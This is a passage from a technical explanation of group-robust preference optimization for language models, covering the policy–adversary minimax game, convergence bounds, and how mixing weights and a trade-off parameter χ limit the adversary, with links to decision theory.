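R_policy + R_adversary = max over α of Σ_t F(θ_t, α) − min over θ of Σ_t F(θ, α_t).

Now divide by T and let θ̄ and ᾱ be the averages of the moves. The payoff is linear in the weights, so averaging F(θ, α_t) over the rounds gives exactly F(θ, ᾱ). If the payoff is convex in θ, then F(θ̄, α) is at most the average of F(θ_t, α). Hence

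max over α of F(θ̄, α) − min over θ of F(θ, ᾱ) ≤ (R_policy + R_adversary)/T.

The left side is the duality gap of the averaged moves, the sum of what both players could still gain by deviating. It is an upper bound on how much θ̄'s worst group loss exceeds the lowest achievable worst group loss. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the gap goes to zero. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed this argument for multiplicative weights in the 1990s.

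Both players have suitable algorithms. If all the losses lie between 0 and B and the adversary sees every group loss in each round, multiplicative weights starting from equal weights has a regret of at most

(ln K)/η_α + η_α B² T/2.

The first term is the regret from moving too slowly from equal weights to the right group, and the second is the regret from overreacting. The best fixed step size balances them and gives a regret of at most B√(2T ln K). With five groups, B = 1 and T = 10,000, the step size and the bound on average regret are both about 0.018. The regret of gradient descent on convex losses also grows as √T, so the duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

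For log-linear policies, GR-IPO can skip the policy's gradient steps. With the weights fixed, minimizing its squared penalty is a weighted regression with an exact solution, and Ramesh and colleagues give a second algorithm that solves this regression in every round. A policy that always plays its best response to the current weights has no positive regret, so only the adversary's regret remains.

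### How many steps the bound requires

Algorithm 1 sees one random pair at a time, so its analysis must also account for noise. Ramesh and colleagues adapt a result of Nemirovski and colleagues (2009) on mirror descent with noisy gradients. Their Proposition 3 says that the averaged model's worst group loss exceeds the best achievable value, in expectation over the random draws, by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√T. The proof gives the full bound:

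2 √( 10 · (N / min_g N_g) · (B_Θ² B_∇² + K B_l² ln K) / T ).

- T is the number of steps, each of which uses one pair.
- N / min_g N_g is the size of the dataset divided by the size of its smallest group.
- B_Θ is the largest permitted length of θ.
- B_∇ is a limit on how steeply the loss on any pair changes with θ.
- B_l is the largest possible loss on a pair.
- K is the number of groups.

Inside the bracket, B_Θ² B_∇² comes from the policy's side of the game and K B_l² ln K from the adversary's. If all three B's are 1 and the sizes are those of the five-country data, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 300,000 steps, or about 117 passes over the 2,539 examples. Training may converge much sooner, since the bound covers the worst case.

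To keep the bound fixed, the number of steps T must grow in proportion to N / min_g N_g, so making the smallest group ten times smaller requires ten times as many steps. In the bird photographs of Sagawa and colleagues, the ratio is 4,795/56, or about 86, compared with 4 for four equal groups. A group with 1 percent of the pairs is drawn once in a hundred steps on average, and its loss is then multiplied by 100. With η_α = 0.01 and a loss of log 2, a single draw doubles the group's weight before renormalisation, and that weight may not be corrected for another hundred steps.

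The guarantee also depends on the limit on θ. For log-linear policies with β = 1, Ramesh and colleagues bound the DPO loss by log 2 + B_φ B_Θ, where B_φ is the greatest length of a feature difference and B_Θ is the limit on θ. Raising this limit tenfold can therefore multiply the required number of steps by up to a hundred. With separable preferences, a looser limit also moves the equilibrium.

The proof treats the two updates as simultaneous, but the algorithm uses the new weight in the policy's step. That weight has just risen because of the same draw, so the policy's gradient is slightly too large on average. The discrepancy is small if a single draw changes the weights only a little, but draws from the smallest groups change them the most.

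### Better ways to draw the groups

Ramesh and colleagues also analyse uniform sampling, which draws every group with equal probability. Their proof replaces N / min_g N_g in the bound with K, though the proposition leaves this factor out. Because min_g N_g is at most N/K, the bound for uniform sampling is never worse, and it is better whenever the groups differ in size. They still chose proportional sampling for Algorithm 1 because they found it the most numerically stable.

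A third option, used in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022), is to draw the group according to the adversary's weights. The policy then takes an ordinary gradient step on the drawn example, without multiplying by a weight, because heavily weighted groups already come up more often. The adversary divides the observed loss by the probability of the draw. It sees the loss of only the drawn group, just as a gambler facing K slot machines sees the payout of only the one just played. This is known as the multi-armed bandit problem, and Soma and colleagues borrow their update rules from it. The policy's gradients are never scaled up, so the number of groups adds noise only to the adversary's updates.

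The table gives the number of steps each bound requires for an error of ε, ignoring constant factors. P stands for B_Θ² B_∇² and A for B_l². The last column sets P and A to 1, uses the five-country data and omits the 1/ε² factor.

| Method | How it draws the group | Steps required | Five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Uniformly | K²(P + A ln K)/ε² | 65 |
| Ramesh and colleagues, Algorithm 1 | In proportion to size | (N/min N_g)(P + K A ln K)/ε² | 74 |
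| Ramesh and colleagues, variant | Uniformly | K(P + K A ln K)/ε² | 45 |
| Soma and colleagues, multiplicative weights | By the adversary's weights | (P + K A ln K)/ε² | 9 |
| Soma and colleagues, Tsallis entropy | By the adversary's weights | (P + K A)/ε² | 6 |

The method in the last row replaces the usual entropy with Tsallis entropy, which removes the logarithm from the rate. Soma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. In their proof, each group's losses are coin flips, and one group's coin may be biased by a small amount δ. Detecting the bias takes about 1/δ² draws from that group, and because the biased group could be almost any of the K groups, the total is about K/δ².

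They also tested the algorithms on census records of 48,842 people, divided into six groups by race and gender, using a linear model to predict income. All the methods converged at roughly the 1/√T rate, but both new ones were faster than Sagawa and colleagues' method. On synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew with the number of groups.

That lower bound concerns the hardest cases. Nguyen and colleagues show that fewer samples suffice if, for every model, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses all exceed those of the other groups by at least λ. The adversary can then ignore the other groups, and β ln K replaces K ln K in the part of the bound that depends on ε. Finding the set takes additional samples, and in the basic version their number grows with K times the number of parameters, divided by λ². All groups that share the largest loss at equilibrium must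 be in the set, so there is no saving in the running example, where A and B tie.

If the dataset is fixed, an algorithm can also take advantage of being able to revisit every example. The method in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022) needs about N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² evaluations of individual losses, compared with K/ε² for the game, up to logarithms and constants. At ε = 0.01, the five-country data would need about 65,000 evaluations with this method and 50,000 with the game. The method becomes attractive when there are many groups.

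The more recent *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) relaxes the rule of one sample per step by letting the number of samples vary. The policy needs only one sample from the adversary's weights, and its regret doesn't depend on how many more arrive, so extra samples help only the adversary.

### Averages, last steps and cycles

All these bounds apply to the average of the models over training. Algorithm 1 returns the last model, which Proposition 3 doesn't cover. The bounds may not hold for the last model, because the players can circle an equilibrium without approaching it.

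Let group A have the loss 0.5 + θ and group B the loss 0.5 − θ, with θ between −0.5 and 0.5. If A's weight is a, the weighted loss is 0.5 + (2a−1)θ, and the equilibrium is at θ = 0 and a = 0.5. Suppose the policy, which sets θ, and the adversary, which sets a, take simultaneous plain gradient steps of size 0.25, starting from θ = 0.1 and a = 0.5. A has the larger loss, so its weight rises to 0.55, then 0.60 and 0.64. The policy responds by lowering θ, which passes zero at the fourth step and reaches −0.04. By then a is 0.65, so the policy keeps lowering θ even though B now has the larger loss. The adversary then moves weight to B, and the same thing happens in reverse. Each step increases the squared distance from the equilibrium by 25 percent, until the players reach the edges of their sets.

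If the players take turns, as in Algorithm 1, the path stays within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but doesn't converge to it. The average of the path does approach the equilibrium, because positions on opposite sides cancel out.

Curvature can stop the cycling by damping it. In the running example, with losses θ² and (1−θ)², the policy's best response changes smoothly with the weights, and small steps spiral inwards, so the last model converges too. The DPO loss is also curved, but it flattens as the model's predicted probability that the preferred answer wins approaches 1, which weakens the damping.

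Another remedy is the Mirror Prox algorithm, in which each player takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to move from the original position. In the linear example, this shrinks the squared distance by about 19 percent per step instead of increasing it. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) uses Mirror Prox for this reason and gives an error proportional to 1/T for smooth convex losses, compared with 1/√T for single steps. The faster rate relies on exact gradients over the dataset, and each step needs two gradient computations. Soma and colleagues point out that the 1/T results for games without noise do not carry over to random sampling.

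### The adversary's step size

With an infinitely large step, the adversary would put all its weight on a single group. Oren and colleagues had earlier trained models by picking the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues report was unstable in some settings. They attribute their algorithm's stability and convergence guarantee to its gradual update. This update made training less than 5 percent slower than ordinary gradient descent.

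The table shows this effect in the running example, starting from θ = 0.2 with equal weights. The adversary moves first, using both exact losses, and the policy then takes a gradient step of size 0.1.

| Step | θ, η_α = 0.5 | Weight on A, η_α = 0.5 | θ, η_α = 40 | Weight on A, η_α = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
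| 5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

With the small step size, θ overshoots a little and then settles at 0.5. With the large step size, nearly all the weight jumps from B to A and back. At step 5, group A has had the larger loss for two rounds but still has almost no weight, because the adversary adds up losses from the start and B's total is still larger. For this policy step size, the players stop converging to the equilibrium once η_α exceeds 36.

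A very small adversary step size has the opposite problem, because the weights fall behind as the model changes. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) bounds the average lag, which is the difference between the payoff of the best possible weights and that of the current ones. One term in the bound is proportional to the policy's step size, so a slower policy helps the adversary keep up. Soma and colleagues got the best results in their experiments with a policy step size that decreased as 1/√t, where t is the current step, and a fixed adversary step size proportional to 1/√T.

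The adversary's step size has to be judged against the scale of the loss. Ramesh and colleagues used 0.5 for GR-DPO on synthetic data but 5 × 10⁻⁷ for GR-IPO on the five-country data. In the five-country runs, β was 0.01, so the target 1/(2β) was 50 and the loss on every pair started at 50², or 2,500. By the rule in Algorithm 1, the first pair from China would raise that country's weight by about 1 percent. A step size of 0.5 would have put all the weight on the first group drawn. Ramesh and colleagues also halved the adversary's step size whenever they reduced the policy's learning rate.

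### What remains for full neural networks

Once training changes the inner layers, the losses are no longer convex, so the regret bound for gradient descent no longer holds. Proposition 3 therefore doesn't apply to such a network, whether the developer keeps the last model or the average. Ramesh and colleagues also trained their language model with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, while the proof assumes plain gradient descent.

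The adversary's regret bound survives, because it requires only that the losses be bounded. From the definition of its regret,

max over g of (1/T) Σ_t L_g(θ_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t F(θ_t, α_t) + R_adversary/T.

So if the weighted loss stays low during training, every group's average loss over the run is low too. The inequality doesn't show whether another network could have done better, and the final model may still do badly on a single group.

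Theorems for reinforcement learning rely on assumptions about the policy's side of the game. Panaganti and colleagues prove that the averages approach a saddle point when the group losses are convex and the sets of moves are bounded, conditions that a language model's parameters don't meet. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) proves convergence for an adversary that is penalised for moving away from fixed reference weights. Its theorem assumes that the policy has low regret, so for a neural network the guarantee depends on how well the optimiser does in practice.

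## How do mixing weights and the trade-off parameter limit the adversary?

In the game so far, the adversary may put all the weight on one group. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too conservative and may worsen average performance. Their Appendix B.4 therefore combines worst-group training with average training. The developer fixes mixing weights μ_1, …, μ_K and a trade-off parameter χ between 0 and 1, and the policy minimises

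J_χ(θ) = (1−χ) Σ_g μ_g L_g(θ) + χ max_g L_g(θ).

The appendix uses the DPO loss for L_g, but any group loss works. At χ = 0, J_χ is an average of the group losses with fixed weights, and at χ = 1 it is the largest group loss.

The mixing weights should be non-negative and sum to 1, although the appendix doesn't state this. A different total changes the meaning of χ. If the weights sum to c, the objective is equivalent to one with normalised weights and a trade-off parameter of χ/((1−χ)c + χ). For example, giving each of five countries a mixing weight of 1 and setting χ to 0.5 has the same effect as giving each a weight of 0.2 and setting χ to 1/6.

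The new objective is still a game. The largest group loss equals the maximum of Σ_g α_g L_g(θ) over all group weights α. The average term doesn't depend on α, so it can move inside the maximum:

J_χ(θ) = max over α of Σ_g ((1−χ)μ_g + χα_g) L_g(θ).

The adversary still chooses α from the whole simplex, but the loss now depends on the effective weights

q_g = (1−χ)μ_g + χα_g.

### A smaller simplex

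The effective weights sum to 1, because (1−χ) + χ = 1. Each α_g lies between 0 and 1, so

(1−χ)μ_g ≤ q_g ≤ (1−χ)μ_g + χ.

The adversary can produce any weights q that sum to 1 and respect every lower bound. When χ > 0, it does so by choosing α_g = (q_g − (1−χ)μ_g)/χ, which is never negative and sums to 1 over the groups. The upper bound adds no restriction, because a group reaches it exactly when all the other groups are at their lower bounds.

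The set of effective weights is the simplex shrunk towards μ until its edges are χ times as long. The adversary can raise group g's weight above μ_g by at most χ(1−μ_g). In the five-country data, if the mixing weights equal each country's share of the examples and χ is 0.25, China's effective weight can range from 0.09 to 0.34, and Japan's from 0.21 to 0.46.

With equal mixing weights, the adversary can give each of the five countries a weight between 0.15 and 0.40. Its best response is to give 0.40 to the country with the largest loss and 0.15 to each of the others. This is a special case of a scheme in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022), which restricts the adversary to a chosen set of weights because group DRO can give overly pessimistic solutions. The developer fixes a list of weights, and the adversary assigns them to the groups.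 With unequal mixing weights, the list depends on which group has the largest loss, so the scheme no longer covers the objective.

### How much the adversary can add

Ramesh and colleagues remark that χ and μ limit the adversary's contribution to the outcome, but they give no formula for it. One follows directly from the objective. Write L_μ(θ) for the reference average Σ_g μ_g L_g(θ) and M(θ) for the largest group loss. Then

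J_χ(θ) − L_μ(θ) = χ (M(θ) − L_μ(θ)).

For a fixed model, the adversary therefore adds χ times the gap between the largest loss and the reference average. In the running example, group A has the loss θ² and group B has (1−θ)², and the mixing weights are their data shares, 0.8 and 0.2. At θ = 0.2, the largest loss is 0.64 and the reference average is 0.16. If χ = 0.25, the adversary can add 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12, raising the payoff to 0.28. At θ = 0.5, both losses are 0.25, so the adversary can add nothing for any χ.

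This formula doesn't tell us how far the adversary moves the trained model. For that, we need to solve the game. When θ is below 0.5, group B has the larger loss, and the adversary's best response makes the effective weights

q_A = 0.8(1−χ) and q_B = 0.2(1−χ) + χ = 0.2 + 0.8χ.

The best response to these weights is θ = q_B, so

θ = 0.2 + 0.8χ,

as long as this value doesn't exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 at χ = 0.375. For larger χ, J_χ falls as θ rises towards 0.5. Beyond 0.5, group A has the larger loss and J_χ rises again. The optimum therefore stays at θ = 0.5.

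| χ | θ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Reference average | Effective weight on B | Added by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

At χ = 0.25, the largest loss has fallen by 0.28 out of a possible 0.39, and the reference average has risen by 0.04 out of a possible 0.09. Early increases in χ raise the average least for each unit of reduction in B's loss. The step from 0 to 0.125 lowers B's loss by 0.15 and raises the average by 0.01, while the step from 0.25 to 0.375 lowers B's loss by 0.11 and raises the average by 0.05.

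The last column rises to 0.045 at χ = 0.1875 and then falls to zero. The adversary adds nothing at χ = 0.375 because the policy has already closed the gap between the groups. A small contribution at the end of training is therefore no evidence that the adversary had little influence on the model.

### Does the restricted game still have an equilibrium?

The conditions for an equilibrium are the same as in the unrestricted game. The adversary still chooses α from the simplex, and the payoff is still linear in α apart from a constant. If the group losses are convex in θ, the payoff is too, because no effective weight is negative. Sion's theorem therefore applies, and an equilibrium exists if Θ is also closed and bounded.

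The restriction doesn't repair the gap in Proposition 1. With perfectly separable preferences and an unbounded Θ, GR-DPO has no equilibrium for any χ.

For χ above 0, the adversary's share of the weight still goes only to the groups with the largest loss, so every other group has an effective weight of (1−χ)μ_g at equilibrium. In the running example with χ = 0.25, training with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give the same model.

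For non-convex losses, a restricted game can have an equilibrium that the unrestricted game lacks. In the earlier two-model example, model 1 has a loss of 1 on group A and 0 on group B, and model 2 has the reverse. The players cycle in the unrestricted game. With mixing weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, A's effective weight can't fall below 0.8(1−χ), which is at least 0.5 when χ is at most 0.375. Model 2 is then a best response to every move the adversary can make. The adversary responds by putting its whole share on B, and neither player can gain by changing. If χ is above 0.375, the adversary can push A's weight below 0.5, and the players cycle again.

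The drawback of the equilibrium in this example is that group B has a loss of 1. A tighter limit makes the game more stable by making the adversary less able to protect a group with a small mixing weight from high loss.

### What happens as χ increases

The table shows the largest loss falling and the reference average rising. Neither can move in the opposite direction if training finds a global optimum for each χ.

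To prove this, take two settings χ < χ′ and let θ and θ′ be optimal models for them. Let D = L_μ(θ′) − L_μ(θ) be the change in the reference average and E = M(θ′) − M(θ) the change in the largest loss. Each model is at least as good as the other under its own setting, so

(1−χ)D + χE ≥ 0,

(1−χ′)D + χ′E ≤ 0.

Multiplying the upper inequality by 1−χ′ and the lower one by 1−χ, then subtracting, cancels the terms in D and leaves (χ−χ′)E ≥ 0. Since χ is smaller than χ′, E cannot be positive, so the largest loss doesn't rise. The upper inequality then implies that D cannot be negative, so the reference average doesn't fall.

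The proof does not assume convexity, so it also applies to neural networks, but only at global optima. Training runs with different values of χ may end in different local minima, and the largest loss can then rise with χ.

If χ′ is below 1, the lower inequality also limits the cost of protecting the worst group:

D ≤ (χ′/(1−χ′)) · (−E).

At χ′ = 0.25 the factor is 1/3, so the reference average can rise by at most a third of the fall in the largest loss. In the running example, moving from χ = 0 to χ = 0.25 lowers the largest loss by 0.28. The average can therefore rise by at most about 0.093, and it actually rises by 0.04.

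Ramesh and colleagues describe the resulting policy as robust "without losing average performance", which is too strong. If the model that is best on average is not already best for the worst group, making the policy more robust normally lowers its average performance. The trade-off parameter controls the size of this loss.

The result applies to the average loss under the mixing weights μ, and an average with other weights can behave differently. In the running example, the average loss with equal weights on the two groups falls from 0.34 at χ = 0 to 0.26 at χ = 0.25. A report that robustness improved or worsened "the average" is hard to interpret unless it states the weights.

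### Groups that are not the worst

Pure worst-group training can neglect every group whose loss is below the maximum. Suppose group A's labels are so noisy that its loss is 0.7 for every θ, while group B's loss is still (1−θ)². At θ = 0.2, the losses are 0.7 and 0.64. At θ = 1, they are 0.7 and 0, which is better for B and no worse for A. The largest loss is 0.7 in both cases, so the two models are equally good under the worst-group objective.

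A model is Pareto-efficient if no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. In the example, θ = 0.2 is an optimum of worst-group training but is not Pareto-efficient. If every mixing weight is positive and χ is below 1, every optimum of J_χ is Pareto-efficient.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that θ is optimal and that some θ′ has a lower loss on group h and no higher loss on any other group. Then M(θ′) is no higher than M(θ), and the reference average is lower by at least μ_h (L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)). Hence

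J_χ(θ′) ≤ J_χ(θ) − (1−χ) μ_h (L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)) < J_χ(θ),

which contradicts the optimality of θ. In the example, any χ below 1 and any positive μ_B make θ = 1 the only optimum.

Both conditions matter, because the factor 1−χ is zero at χ = 1, and a group with a mixing weight of zero has no protection when another group is worse. A local version of the result also holds for neural networks, because the same argument applies to a local minimum and the models close to it.

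The mixing weights help training by putting a lower bound on each group's effective weight. If group B's loss stays below A's by a fixed amount, multiplicative weights shrinks α_B exponentially, and without them the policy would soon stop learning from B. The mixing weights keep B's effective weight from dropping below (1−χ)μ_B, though this bound can be very small. With χ = 0.9 and μ_B = 0.2 it is 0.02, so B's contribution to the gradient may be only a fiftieth of what it would be at full weight, and the policy may need many steps to reach an efficient model.

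Pareto efficiency is a modest guarantee, because average training with positive weights also produces Pareto-efficient models. In the running example, one such model leaves B with sixteen times A's loss.

### When the limit stops binding

In the running example, the restricted adversary produces the same model as the unrestricted one once χ reaches 0.375. This threshold follows from a general condition.

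Let (θ*, α*) be an equilibrium of the unrestricted game, and suppose that

α*_g ≥ (1−χ)μ_g for every group g.

Then α* lies inside the smaller simplex, so the restricted adversary can still choose effective weights equal to α*. It can't improve on them, because no weights in the larger simplex give a higher payoff against θ*. The policy can't improve either, because it faces the same weighted loss as before. The pair is therefore also an equilibrium of the restricted game. If all the mixing weights are positive, we can rearrange the condition as

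χ ≥ 1 − min over g of (α*_g / μ_g).

In the running example, α* is (0.5, 0.5), and the two ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The smaller ratio gives a threshold of 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Group A determines the threshold because its mixing weight, 0.8, is higher than its equilibrium weight, 0.5. The adversary must be able to take 0.3 of the total weight away from A, and it can take at most 0.8χ, so χ must be at least 0.375.

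Above the threshold, changing χ changes the adversary's choice of α but not the model. To keep B's effective weight at 0.5, the adversary needs α_B = 0.2 + 0.3/χ, which is 1 at χ = 0.375, 0.8 at χ = 0.5 and 0.5 at χ = 1. Anyone monitoring training should therefore record q as well as α, since only q shows each group's effective weight.

The formula gives no useful guarantee if any group's loss at θ* is below the maximum. That group's equilibrium weight is zero, so the smallest ratio is zero and the threshold is 1. This may well be the usual case with many groups, because only some of them will tie for the largest loss.

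This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the robust model sometimes remains optimal under different weights. For example, we can add a third group C with loss θ²/2 to the running example and set the mixing weights for A, B and C to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. At θ = 0.5, group C has a loss of only 0.125, so α*_C = 0. In the restricted game, C keeps a positive weight, which pulls θ down. The adversary can offset this by giving more weight to B and less to A, and θ = 0.5 remains optimal for every χ of about 0.29 or more.

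In other cases, the limit changes the solution for every χ below 1. Suppose group A has loss 0.5 + θ² and group B has loss 0.4(1−θ)². Worst-group training chooses θ = 0, where A's loss is at its minimum of 0.5 and B's loss is 0.4, so no tie between the groups keeps the model there. If χ is below 1 and μ_B is positive, the optimal θ is always above 0, because a small increase from 0 barely raises A's loss but lowers B's.

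The shape of the losses also determines whether raising χ changes θ gradually or abruptly. In the running example, θ moves smoothly from 0.2 to 0.5 because the losses curve upwards. The change is abrupt with linear losses of 0.5 + θ for A and 0.5 − θ for B, where θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the mixing weights are 0.8 and 0.2. For any χ below 0.375, A's effective weight stays above 0.5 and the optimum is θ = −0.5, where B's loss is 1. Just above 0.375, the optimum jumps to θ = 0, where both losses are 0.5, and it stays there up to χ = 1.

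### The modified algorithm

Ramesh and colleagues write that Appendix B.4 sets out the necessary changes to the algorithm, but the appendix contains only the objective and its rewriting as a game. We can derive the changes from the payoff. Its slope in α_g is χL_g(θ), because the part with the mixing weights doesn't depend on α. Its gradient in θ is the sum of the group gradients with weights q_g. Substituting both into Algorithm 1 gives these steps:

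1. Draw a group g with probability N_g/N, draw one pair from it and compute the loss l.
2. Multiply α_g by exp(η_α · χ · (N/N_g) · l).
3. Divide all K entries of α by their sum.
4. Compute q_g = (1−χ)μ_g + χα_g.
5. Move θ downhill on l by the gradient times η_θ · (N/N_g) · q_g. If θ has left Θ, replace it with the nearest point in Θ.

At χ = 1 this is the original algorithm. At χ = 0, α never changes, so each pair has a fixed weight. In that case, if μ_g = N_g/N, the factor (N/N_g)q_g is 1 for every pair, which is ordinary training on the pooled data. If μ_g = 1/K, each pair's weight is inversely proportional to its group's size, which Ramesh and colleagues call importance sampling.

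In step 2, χ only multiplies η_α, so leaving it out keeps the same equilibrium but makes the adversary faster, and a smaller η_α is needed to compensate. Leaving χ and μ out of step 5 is a more serious mistake, because the policy then trains on α and plays the unrestricted game.

The algorithm updates α and computes q from it, because any α in the full simplex gives valid effective weights. If it instead updated q directly, by multiplying by exponentials and renormalising, some group's weight could fall below its lower bound, and the algorithm would then need an extra projection back onto the smaller simplex.

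For GR-IPO with a log-linear policy, the exact regression replaces step 5, and each pair in group g gets the weight q_g/N_g instead of α_g/N_g. This can make the regression more stable. Solving it requires inverting a matrix built from the weighted feature differences, and Ramesh and colleagues note that the stability of the IPO solution depends on the rank of the feature matrix. If only one group has data in some feature direction and its α_g approaches zero, the matrix weighted by α_g becomes nearly singular. A positive lower bound on q_g keeps that group's data in the regression.

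### Effects on training

The limit also reduces the noise in the policy's steps. When μ equals the data shares, the factor in step 5 is

(N/N_g) q_g = (1−χ) + χ α_g N/N_g.

For a pair from China, the smallest of the five groups, the original factor ranges from 0 to 8.2, depending on α. With χ = 0.25, it ranges from 0.75 to 2.8.

The convergence proof for Algorithm 1 adapts easily. The adversary's gradient is χ times its former size, and the proof uses the square of that size. The old limit on the policy's gradient still holds. The error of the averaged model, now measured on J_χ, is therefore at most

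2 √( 10 · (N / min_g N_g) · (B_Θ² B_∇² + χ² K B_l² ln K) / T ).

In the earlier five-country calculation, setting χ to 0.25 reduces the steps the bound requires from about 300,000 to about 49,000. These are worst-case figures for two different objectives, so they don't show that the worst group's loss falls six times as fast. Random errors in the adversary's weights do less damage because the restricted adversary has a smaller effect.

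Below the threshold, the algorithm is also less prone to cycle. In the running example with χ = 0.25, group B has the larger loss throughout a smooth approach to the optimum. The adversary's weight therefore moves steadily to B and stays there, and the policy ends up training with fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4. This shift can be slow, because B's loss exceeds A's by 0.2 near the optimum, so with η_α = 0.5 and exact losses the ratio α_B/α_A grows by only about 2.5 percent per step. Above the threshold, the adversary has to balance the groups, as in the unrestricted game.

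### A test with synthetic preferences

The May 2024 preprint contains no experiment with χ. The version Ramesh and colleagues published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, keeps the appendix and adds one test, but no modified algorithm.

The test uses 300 artificial preference pairs with a known reward function, split 20/80 between two groups. Each state represents a prompt and has eight possible actions, which represent answers. The two groups' rewards mirror each other. In one group, each pair compares an action with the one most distant from it, while in the other the two actions are as close as possible. Close actions tend to have similar rewards, which makes that group's preferences harder to learn.

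Ramesh and colleagues trained GR-IPO with χ set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They equate χ = 0 with importance sampling, which corresponds to equal mixing weights. As χ increased from 0 to 1, the largest group loss on validation data fell and the average validation loss rose.

The monotonicity result predicts this pattern, and the setting favours it because the policy is log-linear, which makes the IPO loss convex and the regression in each round exact. The agreement is still informative, because the proof concerns training losses, while the test measured losses on new data, where overfitting could have reversed the order.

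The test doesn't cover the threshold, and it uses only the IPO loss and one pair of groups. The language-model experiments in the same paper compare ordinary IPO with GR-IPO at full strength and don't vary χ. The public code for the synthetic experiments, *GRPO-bandits* by rsshyam, lists its most important settings in its introduction without including χ. Anyone who wants to use the trade-off with a language model therefore has the objective and a small synthetic test, but these experiments provide no settings for χ at that scale.

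## What do the mixing weights and trade-off parameter stand for, and how should they be chosen?

The objective J_χ mixes an average with a maximum. Statisticians and economists worked with this mixture decades before anyone used it to train language models, and their work supports two interpretations of μ and χ. They can describe either what a developer believes about the model's future users or how much each group ought to count. The two interpretations can lead to very different choices of μ and χ.

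### A ceiling on the largest loss

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, considered it reasonable to choose the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss when nobody knows how likely each situation is. This minimax rule ignores any experience the statistician has. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise. The statistician guesses a prior, which is a probability for each situation, and considers only procedures whose worst-case expected loss is within a fixed margin of the minimax value. Among these, the statistician chooses the one with the smallest average expected loss under the prior.

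In the group game, the situations are the groups, the prior is μ and the procedure is the model. If c is the ceiling, the problem is to

minimise L_μ(θ) subject to M(θ) ≤ c,

where L_μ is the reference average and M the largest group loss. A standard way to handle such a constraint is to give it a price λ ≥ 0 and minimise L_μ(θ) + λ(M(θ) − c). The term λc doesn't depend on θ, so we can drop it. Dividing the rest by 1+λ gives

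(1/(1+λ)) L_μ(θ) + (λ/(1+λ)) M(θ),

which is J_χ with χ = λ/(1+λ).

Every model that minimises J_χ for some χ below 1 also solves the ceiling problem with c set to that model's largest loss. Otherwise, some other model would have a lower reference average and no higher maximum, and so a lower J_χ. The converse holds when the losses and Θ are convex and some model has a largest loss strictly below c. In the running example with data shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the minimax value is 0.25. A margin of 0.11 sets the ceiling at 0.36, which group B's loss reaches at θ = 0.4. This model minimises J_χ for χ = 0.25. The Lagrange multiplier on the ceiling is 1/3, because a small increase in θ from 0.4 raises the reference average by a third as much as it lowers B's loss.

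Without convexity, a ceiling on the worst group's loss can select a model that minimizing J_χ would not select for any χ. Suppose the mixing weights are equal and there are three models, with losses for groups A and B of (0, 1), (0.35, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6). Under a ceiling of 0.8, the second model is selected because its average loss of 0.575 is lower than the third's 0.6, and the first exceeds the ceiling. J_χ is lowest for the first model when χ is below 0.2 and for the third when χ is above 0.2. At χ = 0.2, J_χ is 0.6 for both of those models and 0.62 for the second.

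### Distrust of a forecast

Hodges and Lehmann's prior is a guess about how often each situation arises. When the situations are groups, μ is a forecast of the share of future users who will come from each group, and χ measures how much the developer distrusts that forecast.

Robust statistics has a standard formula for this kind of distrust. In 1964, Peter Huber studied data in which a share 1−ε follows an assumed distribution and the remaining share ε can come from anywhere. James Berger and other Bayesian statisticians later applied the idea to priors. A contaminated prior has the form

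(1−ε)π + εq,

where π is the best guess and q is any distribution at all. If we set π = μ, ε = χ and q = α, this is the formula for the effective weights. J_χ(θ) is therefore the highest expected loss under any contaminated version of the forecast. A χ of 0.25 means that the developer relies on the forecast for three quarters of future use and rules out nothing for the rest.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, reached a closely related formula by asking how people bet. A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but would also rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "red or black". No set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies red is more likely than yellow and the second implies the reverse.

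Ellsberg suggested that people score a bet as

ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1−ρ) × (lowest expected payoff under any reasonable distribution),

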